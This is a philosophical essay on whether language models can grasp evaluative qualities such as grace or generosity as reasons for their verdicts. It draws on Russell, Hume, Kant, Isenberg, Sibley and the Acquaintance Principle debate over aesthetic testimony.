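# Whether language models can grasp evaluative qualities as reasons for judgement

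## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of writing how to continue a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. People ask these programs for opinions as well as facts. A program might answer that a painting is graceful, that a poem is sentimental, or that one applicant is a more generous colleague than another, and it usually gives an explanation. These are evaluative qualities, which means that attributing one to something already praises or faults it. When a person calls a painting good because it is graceful, the grace is supposed to be the person's reason. It is much less clear whether a language model can have such a quality as its reason for a judgement, given that it has learned mostly, or only, from what people wrote.

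Suppose a user asks a language model whether a small river landscape in a private collection is any good. The model has no picture of the painting, only an entry in an auction catalogue. The entry's author gives the dimensions, mentions thin paint and a mostly grey palette, and calls the line of the far bank graceful. The model answers that the painting is good, and cites the graceful line and the restrained colour.

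Suppose the user pastes in a sixteen-line elegy for a dog. The model calls the poem weak because it is sentimental, and quotes the last stanza, where the poet tells the reader to weep but has given little reason to.

Finally, a laboratory is hiring a manager. A former supervisor writes that one candidate is generous: she stayed late for a month to teach two junior colleagues a method she had worked out herself, and left her name off their paper. The model recommends her on the grounds that she is generous.

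The three answers look much alike on a screen, but the model has different material to judge from in each case. A poem consists of words in an order, and the model has all of them, so it has nearly the whole poem. It lacks only how the lines sound aloud. For the painting and the candidate it has only reports, and the report on the candidate is better. The catalogue's author has already called the painting "graceful", so a model could reach its verdict by repeating him. Without that word, the entry is mostly measurements and pigment, and it is hard to see how anyone could infer grace from them. The supervisor also uses the evaluative word, "generous", but she describes the conduct behind it, and a careful reader could probably supply the word without her help.

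### What a language model learns from

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the philosophical disputes about these systems, divides their training into two stages. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage, pretraining, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error in those predictions. After "To be or not to", a trained network should put most of its probability on "be". Developers train the network this way on text and code from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words in total. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably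 follow instructions or hold a conversation.

In the second stage, posttraining, developers train the network further on example prompts with suitable responses. People then rank responses, and developers use the rankings to train the network towards answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Some developers use another model to do part of the ranking according to written principles.

A corpus of that size presumably contains many reviews, exhibition catalogues and character references, so the base model could learn which reasons people give for which verdicts. The ranking then favours explanations that people like to read. Neither stage, as described, checks whether the quality a model cites influenced its verdict.

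That is only a ground for suspicion. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring from the fact that developers pretrain these models to predict tokens that this is all the models do. The inference ignores the second stage of training and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. To predict the next sentence of a good review, a network might need to track the qualities of the thing reviewed, or it might rely only on reviewers' habits, and the training objective alone does not settle which.

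Leading models now take images as well as text, so the user could photograph the river landscape and upload it. A model trained only on text is therefore a limiting case, but a useful one, because any grasp of grace it has must have come from what people wrote. Millière and Buckner trace the worry about such models to the "grounding problem" that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990, in which someone who consults only a dictionary goes from symbol to symbol and never reaches the things they stand for.

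Philosophers have imagined thinkers in a similar position. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, discusses "pure thinkers", beings that think without sensing anything. Some of those who hold that thought needs a grounding in the senses may deny that such beings could think, he observes, and others will allow it. He himself ascribes to them thoughts with full truth conditions, which get their content from inference. A near relative is Zoe, a character whom the philosopher Uriah Kriegel invented, but Zoe once had sensory experiences and still has the capacity to process sensory information. A text-only model is further out than Zoe, since it has no such past, although nearly everyone whose writing it learned from did. If Chalmers is right, the lack of senses does not by itself stop a system from thinking about the landscape. Whether it could get as far as the painting's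 grace is another matter. (Nor does an upload close the question for a model that takes images. A system can receive every pixel of a graceful line and still not respond to its grace.)

### Six terms and one candidate

The laboratory's candidate can serve to fix the vocabulary.

Her generosity is the *evaluative quality*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* (2016) lists generous as a standard example of a thick concept, meaning a specific evaluative concept that is also substantially descriptive. Its other examples include courageous and, from aesthetics, gaudy and brilliant. Thin concepts such as good and wrong evaluate without describing much. Philosophers disagree about how evaluation and description combine in a thick concept, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* says only that applying one "seems somehow to involve" both.

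It is also disputed whether all the qualities that critics name carry praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* gives an argument that they do. One can think of a pattern of curving lines without thinking of it as beautiful, but to think of it as elegant is to think of it as beautiful in at least some respect. Jerrold Levinson offers "starkly grim" as a counterexample, since being starkly grim does not always seem to be a way of being beautiful or ugly. A defender can reply that a particular use of the words, in context, picks out a merit or a fault, though Levinson's side may answer that even some particular instances are neutral. The claim that such qualities depend on others is less controversial. A beautiful thing has other features that make it beautiful, just as the evenings and the missing name make the candidate generous.

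A *verdict* is an overall judgement that something is good or bad of its kind, or better than another thing, for example that a candidate is strong, or the strongest of five. This usage follows the philosopher Frank Sibley. Hamilton recommends it in *Aesthetic and Artistic Verdicts* because it is more precise than "criticism" or "appreciation", which can also mean description or interpretation.

A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of a judgement, a feeling or an action, whether or not anyone notices it. The phrase "counts in favour of" is T. M. Scanlon's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) builds its account of reasons for acting around it. The same relation seems to hold for other responses. The fact that an election is coming can be a reason to register to vote and also a reason to fear that things will get worse. Most philosophers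 take normative reasons to be facts. If the supervisor made up the evenings and the paper, and the candidate is actually mean with her time, then generosity is not a reason to hire her, even if the letter reads well.

The *stated reason* is what a person or model offers in support of a verdict, here "she is generous". The *basis* is what the verdict actually depends on. The two can coincide, and one hopes they often do. But the model might have recommended her because the letter was long or came on a famous university's letterhead, and have written the sentence about generosity because recommendations contain such sentences. The stated reason and the basis often differ in people too. *Reasons for Action* describes a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She can say publicly that the tax will reduce child obesity,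 which is true and a perfectly good reason for it, but that is not the basis of her decision.

To *possess* a reason is to stand in a relation to it that lets one respond to it. Suppose a rival for the job is even more generous, but none of his referees mentioned it. His generosity is a normative reason to prefer him, but neither the model nor the hiring committee possesses that reason. The philosopher Errol Lord describes possessed reasons as those "within your ken in a privileged way". Way, in *How Important Are Possessed Reasons?*, disputes much of Lord's theory but accepts that someone who is not in a position to know a fact plausibly cannot act in light of it. Theories differ on what possession requires beyond being in a position to know.

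### Acquaintance and description

The contrast between having the poem and having a report of the painting is close to one Bertrand Russell drew in 1912 in *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy*. Russell says we are acquainted with anything of which we are directly aware, without inference or reliance on any knowledge of truths. His example is the colour of his table. He can say that it is brown and rather dark, but these truths don't make him know the colour itself any better than he did when he saw it. We know something by description when we know that exactly one thing fits a phrase of the form "the so-and-so". For example, we know that the man with the iron mask existed, and much else about him, without knowing who he was.

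On this view, a catalogue's author could write pages of true statements about the grey in the river landscape, and the reader would still not know that grey.

Russell distinguishes degrees of closeness in how we know a person. Bismarck may have been acquainted with himself. His friends were acquainted only with the sights and sounds they connected with his body, and they knew his mind by description. Later generations know him only as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire" and through a vague mass of history. The supervisor is roughly in the position of Bismarck's friends, while the model and the hiring committee are in that of the later generations. The candidate's case therefore differs from the painting's. A doubtful reader of the catalogue can go and look at the painting, but even the best-placed witness to someone's generosity has only that person's conduct to go on.

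Russell's notion of acquaintance is stricter than the one writers on art usually need. He denies that we are acquainted with the table as a physical object, and allows acquaintance only with the colour, shape and hardness it presents to us. In the looser sense, a visitor who stands in front of the landscape is acquainted with it and perhaps with its grace. Richard Wollheim uses this looser sense in his Acquaintance Principle, the claim that aesthetic judgements must rest on first-hand experience of their objects.

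Two of Russell's claims suggest different conclusions about a text-only model. He holds that every proposition we can understand must consist wholly of things with which we are acquainted. If that is true, and the model is acquainted with nothing, it does not understand its own verdict on the painting, and there is little left to ask. The model might be acquainted with something, since Russell counts general ideas such as whiteness and brotherhood among the objects of acquaintance, and even the name "Julius Caesar", as a noise or shape. But acquaintance is a kind of awareness, and whether a model is aware of anything is disputed. Russell also thinks knowledge by description matters chiefly because it takes us beyond the limits of our private experience. Our assurance that Bismarck was an astute diplomatist, for example, usually comes from testimony "heard or read". A human reader of the catalogue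 also has only the description, and seems to learn something from it, though that reader has seen other rivers and other greys.

### Three meanings of "grounded in reasons"

Someone who says that the model's recommendation is grounded in reasons may mean only that *the stated reasons are true and favour the verdict*. Here, that would mean that the candidate is generous and that generosity counts in favour of a laboratory manager. Checking this requires knowledge of the candidate and the job but not of the model, so even a sentence picked at random could meet this standard.

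A stronger claim is that *the verdict depends on the reasons stated*. This is a claim about how the system works, and experiments can provide evidence about it. An experimenter could rewrite the letter to say that the candidate charged her juniors for the lessons and put her name first on their paper, keep the length and letterhead the same, and see whether the recommendation changes. Deleting only the word "generous" would be a poor test, because the letter would still mention the evenings, which show her generosity.

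Researchers can also look inside the network, as Millière and Buckner explain with an example from grammar. A simple classifier, called a probe, can learn to detect from a network's internal activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the network contains that information, but it might not use it. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which Lasri and colleagues erased the information about number, and the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects. This is strong evidence that the model had been relying on that information. Researchers could in principle run the same kind of experiment on generosity, though grammatical number is far easier to isolate.

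Whether a stated reason is true is a separate question from whether the verdict depends on it. If the supervisor lied, the verdict may depend entirely on a generosity that does not exist, just as Othello kills Desdemona for an infidelity that never happened. If the letterhead determined the verdict, the stated reason may be true without having affected it.

The most demanding claim is that *the system possesses the reasons as reasons*. A crude filter might pass any letter in which a referee describes unpaid help to a colleague. Its output can be correct, and it depends on something very close to generosity, yet few people would say that the filter has a reason for anything. *Reasons for Action* contains a human version of the puzzle, from Julia Markovits. A man runs into a burning house to help a trapped child escape, but only because he expects praise and a reward. In a sense he acts for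 the reason that the child is trapped. Yet he does not respond to that fact as the moral reason it is, one that has to do with the value of the child's life.

Philosophers disagree about what the man lacks. Some say he lacks the right kind of concern, a desire to save the child for the child's own sake. Others say he lacks a kind of knowledge, either that the fact is a normative reason or of how to treat such a reason appropriately. If concern is required, a language model that cares about nothing does not possess the candidate's generosity as a reason, however well its recommendations track it. If knowing how to treat the reason is enough, the model's behaviour over many letters, including some awkward ones, starts to look like the right sort of evidence that it possesses the reason.

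## Hume, Kant, Isenberg and Sibley on reasons in criticism, 1757 to 1959

Long before there were language models, philosophers asked what it takes for a human critic to respond to a quality as a reason. At the beginning of the eighteenth century, rationalists held that people reason their way to a judgement of beauty, typically by inferring it from principles or applying concepts. The theory of taste developed partly to correct this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic*. Its defenders held that the judgement of beauty is immediate, and they therefore had to explain why some critics deserve more trust than others and what critics are doing when they give reasons.

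### Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume treats beauty as a feeling that objects produce in people, not as a quality of the objects. He still thinks it absurd to rank the poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. His standard is the joint verdict of "true judges", who have good sense, delicacy, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

Hume explains delicacy of taste, the ability to pick out every ingredient in a mixture, with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a hogshead of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. People laugh at them both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The key and thong prove, independently of anyone's palate, that the wine had the qualities the kinsmen cited. Critics of painting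 seldom have proof of this kind.

If good art is whatever true judges approve, and a true judge is someone who approves good art, the definitions are circular and can't be used to identify either. Hume answers that whether a person has good sense and a delicate imagination is a question of fact, which people can argue about as they do other facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains that many recent interpreters follow Peter Kivy (1967) in seeing a regress where earlier ones saw a circle. The regress arises because judging whether someone's responses are delicate enough, or rest on the right comparisons, requires further evaluations, which also depend on someone's taste.

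A large language model can look like Hume's ideal judge. It has processed more poetry and criticism than anyone could read in a lifetime, it can compare a text with many others, and it has no friends whose work it might favour. Even if it has no feelings, it has learned from what people have written about theirs. The case for this resemblance is much stronger for some of the five marks than for others, and stronger for the dog's elegy than for the river landscape.

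Hume uses *practice* to mean the frequent survey of a particular kind of beauty, and he wants the judge to go over the individual work more than once. A model trained on text has practised on elegies in something like this sense, since it presumably learned to continue them. A text-only model has had no practice on paintings, only on what people write after looking at them, so it is roughly in the position of someone who knows wine only from reading wine columns. Hume does allow that critics can improve their readers, since many people with only a faint perception of beauty can relish a fine stroke once someone points it out. But those readers have the work in front of them, which a text-only model does not when the work is a painting.

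*Delicacy* divides in the same way. Someone who has read the kinsmen's tasting notes can repeat "leather" and "iron", but he can't find the iron in the next hogshead. A model reading the elegy might well notice small things that a hasty reader misses, such as a word that is there only for the rhyme, and one can test this with new poems. But Hume also ties delicacy to a sensibility for the finer emotions, which reading does not obviously supply, and he says that practice makes a person's *feeling* more exact. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a rule such as "an aftertaste of iron spoils a good wine" could give someone a belief about the wine without the sentiment. If a model feels nothing, practice can improve only its discrimination.

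The model seems well supplied with *comparison*. Hume thought people fix their words of praise and blame by comparison alone, because even the coarsest daubing has some lustre of colour and will delight a person who has seen nothing better. A model that has processed many elegies can compare the dog's elegy with them. (Weighing the probabilities of possible next words is not this kind of comparison, because it ranks ways of continuing a text, not works.) With paintings it can compare only descriptions, and each reviewer's "graceful" was relative to the pictures that reviewer had seen. Hume warns at the start of his essay that everyone who speaks a language applauds elegance and blames affectation, since that is part of what the words mean, but that critics stop agreeing when they come to particular works. A model can easily learn from text that elegance is a merit, but it is much harder to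 learn that way which pictures are elegant.

*Freedom from prejudice* requires the judge to consider only the object and to adopt the point of view that the work supposes, such as that of an ancient orator's audience, so having no friends or enemies is not enough. A model that has learned from many centuries of writing may be rather good at adopting such points of view. It can consider the elegy alone if nobody tells it who the poet is. For the landscape, it has only the auction house's description to consider, and auction houses want to sell paintings. The model may also have absorbed the partialities of the people whose writing it was trained on.

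The quality the model most plausibly has is *good sense*, the grasp of how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose. A critic can notice that the last stanza contains a command to weep before the poem has given any cause for grief by reasoning about means and ends, without needing a palate.

Some interpreters think that Hume's true judges are ideals whom no actual person matches, in which case a model that falls short is like every human critic in that respect. But the circularity is a worse problem for the model than for a human critic. Hume recommends testing a person's delicacy against the exemplary works and principles that nations and ages have agreed on. A language model trained on their writings will call Homer admirable whether or not it can tell a good line from a bad one, so its agreement shows mainly that the verdict was in its training data. In a fairer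 test, based on Hume's story of the hogshead, a skilled poet could write a new elegy with one small deliberate fault and see whether the model finds it.

### Kant on judging for oneself

Immanuel Kant, who read Hume's essay in translation, was less concerned with who judges well. He argued in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790) that a judgement of taste has to be the judge's own. In one of his examples, a young poet goes on believing that his poem is beautiful although the public and his friends disagree. He may give in to them because he wants recognition, but he changes his mind only later, when practice has sharpened his own judgement. Similarly, someone who does not find a building beautiful can hear a hundred people praise it and still not agree. Their praise may make him wonder whether he has seen enough buildings, much as a man who takes a distant shape for a wood begins to doubt his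 eyes when everyone else calls it a town. But the agreement of others can never establish that the building is beautiful, whereas enough witnesses can establish that the shape is a town.

Kant also denies that proofs can settle a judgement of taste. If a poet cites the critics Batteux and Lessing to show that his poem obeys every rule, Kant refuses to listen and would sooner suppose that the rules are wrong. If somebody lists all the ingredients of a dish and rightly says that Kant likes each of them, Kant will still taste the dish himself before judging it. In both cases, his reason is that he must feel the pleasure immediately in the presentation of the object. "All tulips are beautiful" is therefore a generalisation from judgements of taste, rather than a judgement of taste itself.

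A verdict on the landscape based on the catalogue is at best a generalisation of this sort. If the model feels no pleasure, its verdict on the elegy also fails Kant's test, even though the model has all sixteen lines.

Kant allows learning from others. He says that taste, more than any other faculty, needs examples of what people have esteemed longest. He distinguishes following a predecessor, which means going to the same sources the predecessor drew on, from imitating him. Later mathematicians take the ancient ones as models without merely copying them. So a language model's judgements would not be imitations merely because it learned from critics. They would be imitations if it never went back to the work, and in the case of the landscape it cannot go back.

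Collins, in *A Norm of Aesthetic Assertion and Its Semantic (In)Significance*, turns the Kantian demand into a rule about what people may say. A speaker may assert that something is beautiful only if she takes pleasure in her own experience of it, and only if that pleasure does not come from her peculiarities. Collins imagines Smith, who has never seen Ozu's film *Tokyo Story* and calls it beautiful because critics' polls rate it highly. Collins thinks that Smith's claim is true but that he is in no position to assert it. A model that called the landscape beautiful would be in much the same position. But a user who only wants to know whether to go and see the painting could still learn something true from the model.

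### Isenberg on what a critic's reason is for

In "Critical Communication" (1949), Arnold Isenberg offered an explanation of why critics give reasons if those reasons cannot prove that a work is good. He attacks the view that a critic's argument has three parts: a verdict, such as "this painting is good"; a reason, such as "the far bank is a single unbroken line"; and a norm that connects them, here "any painting with a single unbroken line is to that extent good". On this view, the reason serves as a premise. But nobody believes the norm, and readers do not seem to need it. Sibley's "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959) quotes Isenberg's claim that there is no purely descriptive statement in all of criticism of which anybody would say beforehand, "if it is true, I shall like that work so much the better", but Sibley finds this claim highly questionable.

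Isenberg argues instead that a critic's reason directs perception. His example is a critic's remark that the outline of some figures in a painting by El Greco rises and falls like a wave. Plenty of poor pictures contain wavelike outlines, so the remark gives little support to any verdict. It gets the reader to look along this particular outline, where she sees something that the words only indicated. She then bases her verdict on what she has seen.

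On this account, the catalogue points to features that a text-only model cannot perceive, though the model can read the last stanza of the elegy.

Sibley lists seven things that critics do to persuade others. They point out plain features, name the quality itself, link the two, use similes and metaphors, draw comparisons, repeat themselves, and add gestures and tones of voice. A text-only model can do all of these except the last. Without having seen anything, it might write a sentence about the landscape that draws a visitor's eye to the right stretch of bank, which is all that Isenberg asks of a critic's reason. A stated reason can therefore succeed as criticism without being evidence of what the verdict was based on.

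### Sibley on delicate and insipid pictures

Sibley complains that Isenberg mixes questions about aesthetic qualities with questions about verdicts and likings. He separates two links. The first connects non-aesthetic features, which anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can notice, to aesthetic qualities such as delicacy, triteness and sentimentality. The second connects those qualities to the verdict. His paper is about the first link.

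Sibley grants that aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic features, as delicacy may depend on pastel shades and curving lines, but he denies that any set of non-aesthetic features is ever sufficient for an aesthetic quality. Other concepts do have sufficient conditions. Four equal sides and four right angles make a figure square. The list of abilities relevant to intelligence is open, but skill at chess can count only in favour of calling someone intelligent, and nobody can deny that a person with enough such abilities is intelligent. Offer and acceptance are enough for a contract unless something such as fraud or duress voids it. By contrast, no description of a vase, however full, forces anyone to admit that the vase is delicate. A description can at most rule a quality out. For example, a painting that consists solely of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a pale fawn ground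 cannot be garish.

Suppose that a pupil painted a companion to the river landscape. Both pictures have thin paint, pale greys, slender lines, gentle curves and no sharp contrasts, but the master's is delicate and the pupil's is insipid. Adding to the description separates them only until another insipid picture fits the longer version. Someone notices that the master's line thins where light falls on the bank, while the pupil's keeps one width throughout, and proposes the thinning line as the missing condition. The pupil puts one into his next painting, where it makes the bank look as though it were giving way, and the picture is as insipid as before. Sibley observes that the features typical of delicacy are virtually identical with those of the anaemic and the washed-out. The master's picture is delicate because of that particular line among those particular greys, and the same line may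 spoil another painting.

The laboratory's candidate is a different case, because Sibley treats lazy, intelligent and courageous as concepts that do have conditions for their use, and generous seems to belong with them. If the supervisor's account of her conduct is true, and no discreditable motive explains it, it is hard to deny that she was generous.

Sibley claims that taste follows no rules and that it needs perception, and the two claims have to be considered separately when the judge is a machine. He makes the second claim most bluntly in a 1965 paper, in a passage Cavedon-Taylor quotes in *Reasoned and Unreasoned Judgment*. Sibley says there that people have to see the grace of a work or hear the frenzy in the music, and that anyone who thinks they could judge without perceiving has misunderstood aesthetic judgement.

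Sibley's claim about rules is only a limited problem for language models. A network learns about delicacy from examples rather than from a list of conditions, and on Sibley's account so do people. He adds that people cannot extract from the examples any principles, however complex, that would guide them in new cases. Someone might object that a trained network is such a principle, expressed in numerical weights. But Sibley's argument concerns what a description entitles a person to conclude beyond question. He agrees that aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic features, so a system with access to all the relevant features might track the qualities fairly reliably, even if none of its evidence amounted to proof. The claim is an obstacle when the system has only a description of a painting, because "thin paint, grey palette" leaves out the one line that matters. It is hardly an obstacle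 for a poem, since the system has the full text.

The claim about perception is harder to answer. Sibley imagines a man without taste who hides this by working out generalisations and guessing shrewdly, and who is often right. But he guesses that an object is delicate without seeing that it is, and a slight change in the object could make his calculations wrong. Someone could falsely tell him that a thing was delicate and invent an explanation, and he would not notice. Left to himself, he would have no more reason to choose tasteful objects than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places.

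This man resembles a language model, but he has two failings, and a model could have one without the other. He is unreliable, and he doesn't perceive the qualities he names. Experimenters can test a model's reliability by changing a single word of the elegy or by offering the model a false explanation. A model that passed many such tests would no longer be much like someone who, in Sibley's words, "might as easily have been wrong as right". Whether it perceived the poem's qualities would depend on what perceiving a poem involves, which is surely more than seeing ink. If it is enough to follow the words in order and register how they bear on one another, a model might perceive that the elegy is sentimental. But if perceiving the sentimentality includes feeling the poem's emotional pull and resenting it, a model would also have to meet Kant's demand for feeling.

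### Principles and inferences

Some philosophers have defended general principles of criticism. Monroe Beardsley, in *Aesthetics* (1958), traced critics' reasons back to three standards, the unity, complexity and intensity of a work. Noël Carroll, in *On Criticism* (2009), ties his principles to kinds of work and their purposes, so that a successful pratfall is a merit in a slapstick comedy without being a merit in art generally. (Researchers have since prompted language models with Carroll's framework.)

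These principles concern the link from qualities to verdicts, so they do not contradict Sibley's 1959 argument. He does say in passing, though, that he would deny that "good" depends on criteria such as balance and profundity. If Beardsley or Carroll is right, a model that knew the landscape to be graceful might well have something that counts towards calling it good, but it would still be relying on the catalogue for the judgement that the landscape is graceful.

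*Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* (2009) starts from Sibley's thesis and reaches a sceptical conclusion. It argues that aesthetic qualities are incommensurable, even between very similar works, so people have no rational basis for the comparisons they habitually make. On this view, neither a language model nor a human judge would have a rational basis for ranking one elegy above another.

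Cavedon-Taylor argues against the claim that only perception or feeling can justify an aesthetic judgement. He observes that people defend such judgements by pointing to the colours and the lines. If perception did all the justifying, one would expect them to say that the thing looks elegant to them and that their introspection is in good order, but they seldom do. He argues that if pointing to these features is enough to show that the judgement is reasonable, the features must support it by some kind of inference. Sibley would reply that critics point to features to explain a quality or to get others to see it, and Isenberg would presumably have agreed. Cavedon-Taylor accepts that critics do this but thinks they also justify their judgements. He concedes that his argument is indirect.

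Cavedon-Taylor's more direct argument uses two musicians. Ella, an accomplished cellist, looks at a score in a minor key with a very slow tempo marking. She has never heard the piece, but she has always found such pieces sombre and concludes that this one is too. Her friend Noah, who is learning the trumpet, can tell only that his score is for brass quintet, in a major key and fairly quick, and for no apparent reason he thinks it is sombre. If perception and feeling were the only possible grounds, the two judgements would be equally worthless, which they plainly are not. Ella may be wrong, since slow music in a minor key can be solemn, peaceful or characterless. But a good reason need not guarantee its conclusion, so Cavedon-Taylor can accept Sibley's thesis that no description suffices for an aesthetic quality and still hold that a description may make the quality likely. Artists rely on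 this whenever they predict the effect of a technique. He adds that people cannot readily detect some qualities, such as being original or derivative, just by looking at a work. A well-read model might be better placed to judge those than a visitor to the gallery.

Sibley reserved the word "judgement" for cases of perception. In his usage, someone who has not perceived a quality merely attributes it, as a colour-blind man may infer that something is green. Cavedon-Taylor calls this a stipulation, and he seems right that it cannot show that Ella's inference is bad.

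A text-only model that inferred grace from the catalogue's other details would have better grounds than Noah, because it has correlations to go on, but worse grounds than Ella. Ella reasons from memories of pieces she has heard, and she can change her mind if she plays the new one and does not find it sombre. The model's correlations link descriptions to the words other people chose after looking, so its inference rests on their word. According to Wollheim's Acquaintance Principle, nobody's word can be enough for an aesthetic judgement.

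## The Acquaintance Principle and the dispute over testimony, 1980 to the present

Wollheim stated his principle in the second edition of *Art and Its Objects* (1980): judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects", and people cannot pass them on "except within very narrow limits". He seems to have regarded this as close to a truism. He thought moral judgements were different, so the hiring committee may take the supervisor's word that the candidate is generous, though nobody may rely on the cataloguer for the judgement that the river landscape is graceful.

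The later dispute is mostly about *pure testimony*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) illustrates it with a speaker who says that a work by Matisse is beautiful and gives no reasons or description. A hearer who believes this because the speaker said it is deferring. She is still deferring if she checks that the speaker is generally honest and competent but doesn't check the claim itself. A model that calls the landscape graceful because the cataloguer did is deferring in the same way.

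### Knowledge, the right to judge, and what a judgement is

Sauchelli (2023), in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, finds three readings of Wollheim's "must" in the literature. Some philosophers take the principle to concern knowledge, so that someone who has never experienced the landscape cannot know that it is graceful. Others take it to concern the right to judge. She may know from a reliable critic that the landscape is graceful, but she still ought not to judge that it is. A third group takes it as a claim about what an aesthetic judgement is. Lopes, in *Aesthetic Acquaintance*, holds that someone who has only heard that a road is beautiful is not in a position to make an aesthetic judgement about it at all, so the question of whether she is entitled to make one does not arise.

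A user deciding whether to travel to see the landscape painting should treat the model's answer differently depending on which reading of the principle is right. If the principle concerns knowledge, the model does not know that the painting is graceful and so cannot tell her that it is. If it concerns the right to judge, the model may pass on good information, and she only has to avoid adopting the verdict as her own until she has seen the painting. If it concerns the nature of judgement, the model has at most a belief about the painting, though that belief may be true and well supported.

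Hopkins (2006), in *How to Form Aesthetic Belief*, complained that nobody had separated rules about which methods yield knowledge, which he calls norms of availability, from rules about which of those methods people may use, which he calls norms of use. Optimists often ask why, if a painting's beauty can be known, one person could not pass that knowledge to another. This is a fair question for someone who denies that testimony yields aesthetic knowledge, but it is no objection to someone who grants that it does and objects only to people relying on testimony.

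Hopkins also notices that experiencing the object is too weak a condition. Suppose a visitor looks at the landscape, sees that the line of the bank is thin, and uses a rule that thin lines are graceful to conclude that it is graceful. She has seen the painting without seeing its grace. He therefore adds that she must grasp, on the basis of her experience, that the line is graceful. A multimodal model that recognised a photograph of a famous painting and then repeated what reviewers had written would fail this stronger condition, even if taking in the photograph counted as experience.

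### Optimists and pessimists

Pessimists usually argue from cases. Alison Hills imagines that the editor of the film magazine *Sight and Sound* tells Evelyn that *Citizen Kane* is one of the greatest films of all time. Hills thinks it would be odd for Evelyn to form a confident opinion that the film is excellent simply by taking his word for it. Most people seem to share this intuition but disagree about what explains it.

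In 2011 Hopkins divided pessimists using the distinction he had drawn in 2006. "Unavailability" pessimists hold that testimony yields no aesthetic knowledge. Some hold this because they deny that there are any aesthetic truths. But then the visitor in front of the painting does not know that it is graceful either, and pessimists want her to be better placed than someone who has only heard about it. Others accept aesthetic truths but hold that nobody fully comprehends "this is beautiful" without experiencing that particular beauty. Malcolm Budd replied that a person may need some experience of green to understand that a thing is green, but does not need to have seen that thing's shade. His reply seems right for the human reader of the catalogue, who has seen other graceful lines, but it does not show that a text-only model can understand the judgement, because the model has never seen any.

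"Unusability" pessimists such as Hopkins accept that testimony can yield aesthetic knowledge, but hold that a further norm forbids people to form aesthetic beliefs that way. The norm might be the Acquaintance Principle or a requirement to grasp the aesthetic grounds of the belief. One objection is that only norms of knowledge and evidence govern belief, so a state governed by any other norm would not be a belief. Another is that people often choose films on friends' recommendations, and reasonably so. According to Focosi's *Acquaintance Principle* (2018), Hopkins replies that the norm does not apply in such cases until the person has seen the film. This makes his view compatible with ordinary practice, but it also means that the norm does not apply in most situations where someone would ask a language model about a painting.

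Optimists think that people can legitimately form aesthetic judgements on testimony under the right conditions. Aaron Meskin thinks the problem with aesthetic testimony is practical, and that in principle it could be as good as any other testimony. On his account, people are more often insincere about art than about other things, because of snobbery, and more often incompetent, because few have the necessary education. A language model learned the word "graceful" from many such people. Learning from so many might cancel out the mistakes of individual reviewers, but probably not a snobbery that most of them shared.

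Rebecca Wallbank locates the problem in the hearer, who cannot tell which critics are reliable. If a critic and a hearer agree about works they have both seen, this shows that their taste is similar, but it may be bad. The same would be true of a model whose verdicts matched a user's. Hopkins objects to arguments of this sort because people can hardly verify their own taste either, so the doubt extends to first-hand judgements.

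Jon Robson's optimism is more thoroughgoing. He argues that if aesthetic judgements are anything like ordinary beliefs, optimism more or less follows. He also doubts that people are as reluctant to defer as they suppose, because they are poor at identifying where their own aesthetic judgements came from. (Daniel Whiting, by contrast, argues that bare testimony never makes an aesthetic belief rational.)

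The best cases for the optimists are lost works and performances, which nobody can now experience for themselves. People have opinions about their merits, and few find this improper. Everyone alive knows a lost painting only as a text-only model reading the catalogue would, except that people have seen other paintings. Pessimists can say that their norm lapses here too, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they must then explain why. Or they can say that the speaker is only reporting a reputation, which is surely the natural way to read "Cleopatra was the most beautiful woman in the ancient world". If a model's "graceful" means that people who saw the painting called it graceful, a pessimist need not object, but the model is then relaying a verdict rather than giving its own.

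### Objects, properties and stand-ins

Sauchelli defends the principle as a condition on justified aesthetic belief and splits it into two parts. *Object-acquaintance* requires experience of the object or a proper surrogate for it. *Property-acquaintance* requires experience of the aesthetic property or a surrogate for it. A blindfolded visitor who taps the landscape with a finger is in some sense acquainted with the object, but not with its visual grace. The experience must be in the right format, which for visual qualities is visual.

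Sauchelli adopts Paisley Livingston's definition, on which one thing is an adequate surrogate, or stand-in, for another if it directly presents enough of the relevant aesthetic features or, when it is a depiction, if enough of them can be observed in it. Photographs are the obvious example, though they serve some pictures better than others. Hopkins remarks that much of Cézanne's intensity is lost in reproduction, while Hopper's blandness comes through perfectly. A photograph of the landscape would probably show the line of the bank well enough, but the thinness of the paint less well. Properties can have surrogates too. Someone who has seen how Titian balances the figures in *Diana and Actaeon* has a reasonable idea of how he balances them in *Diana and Callisto*.

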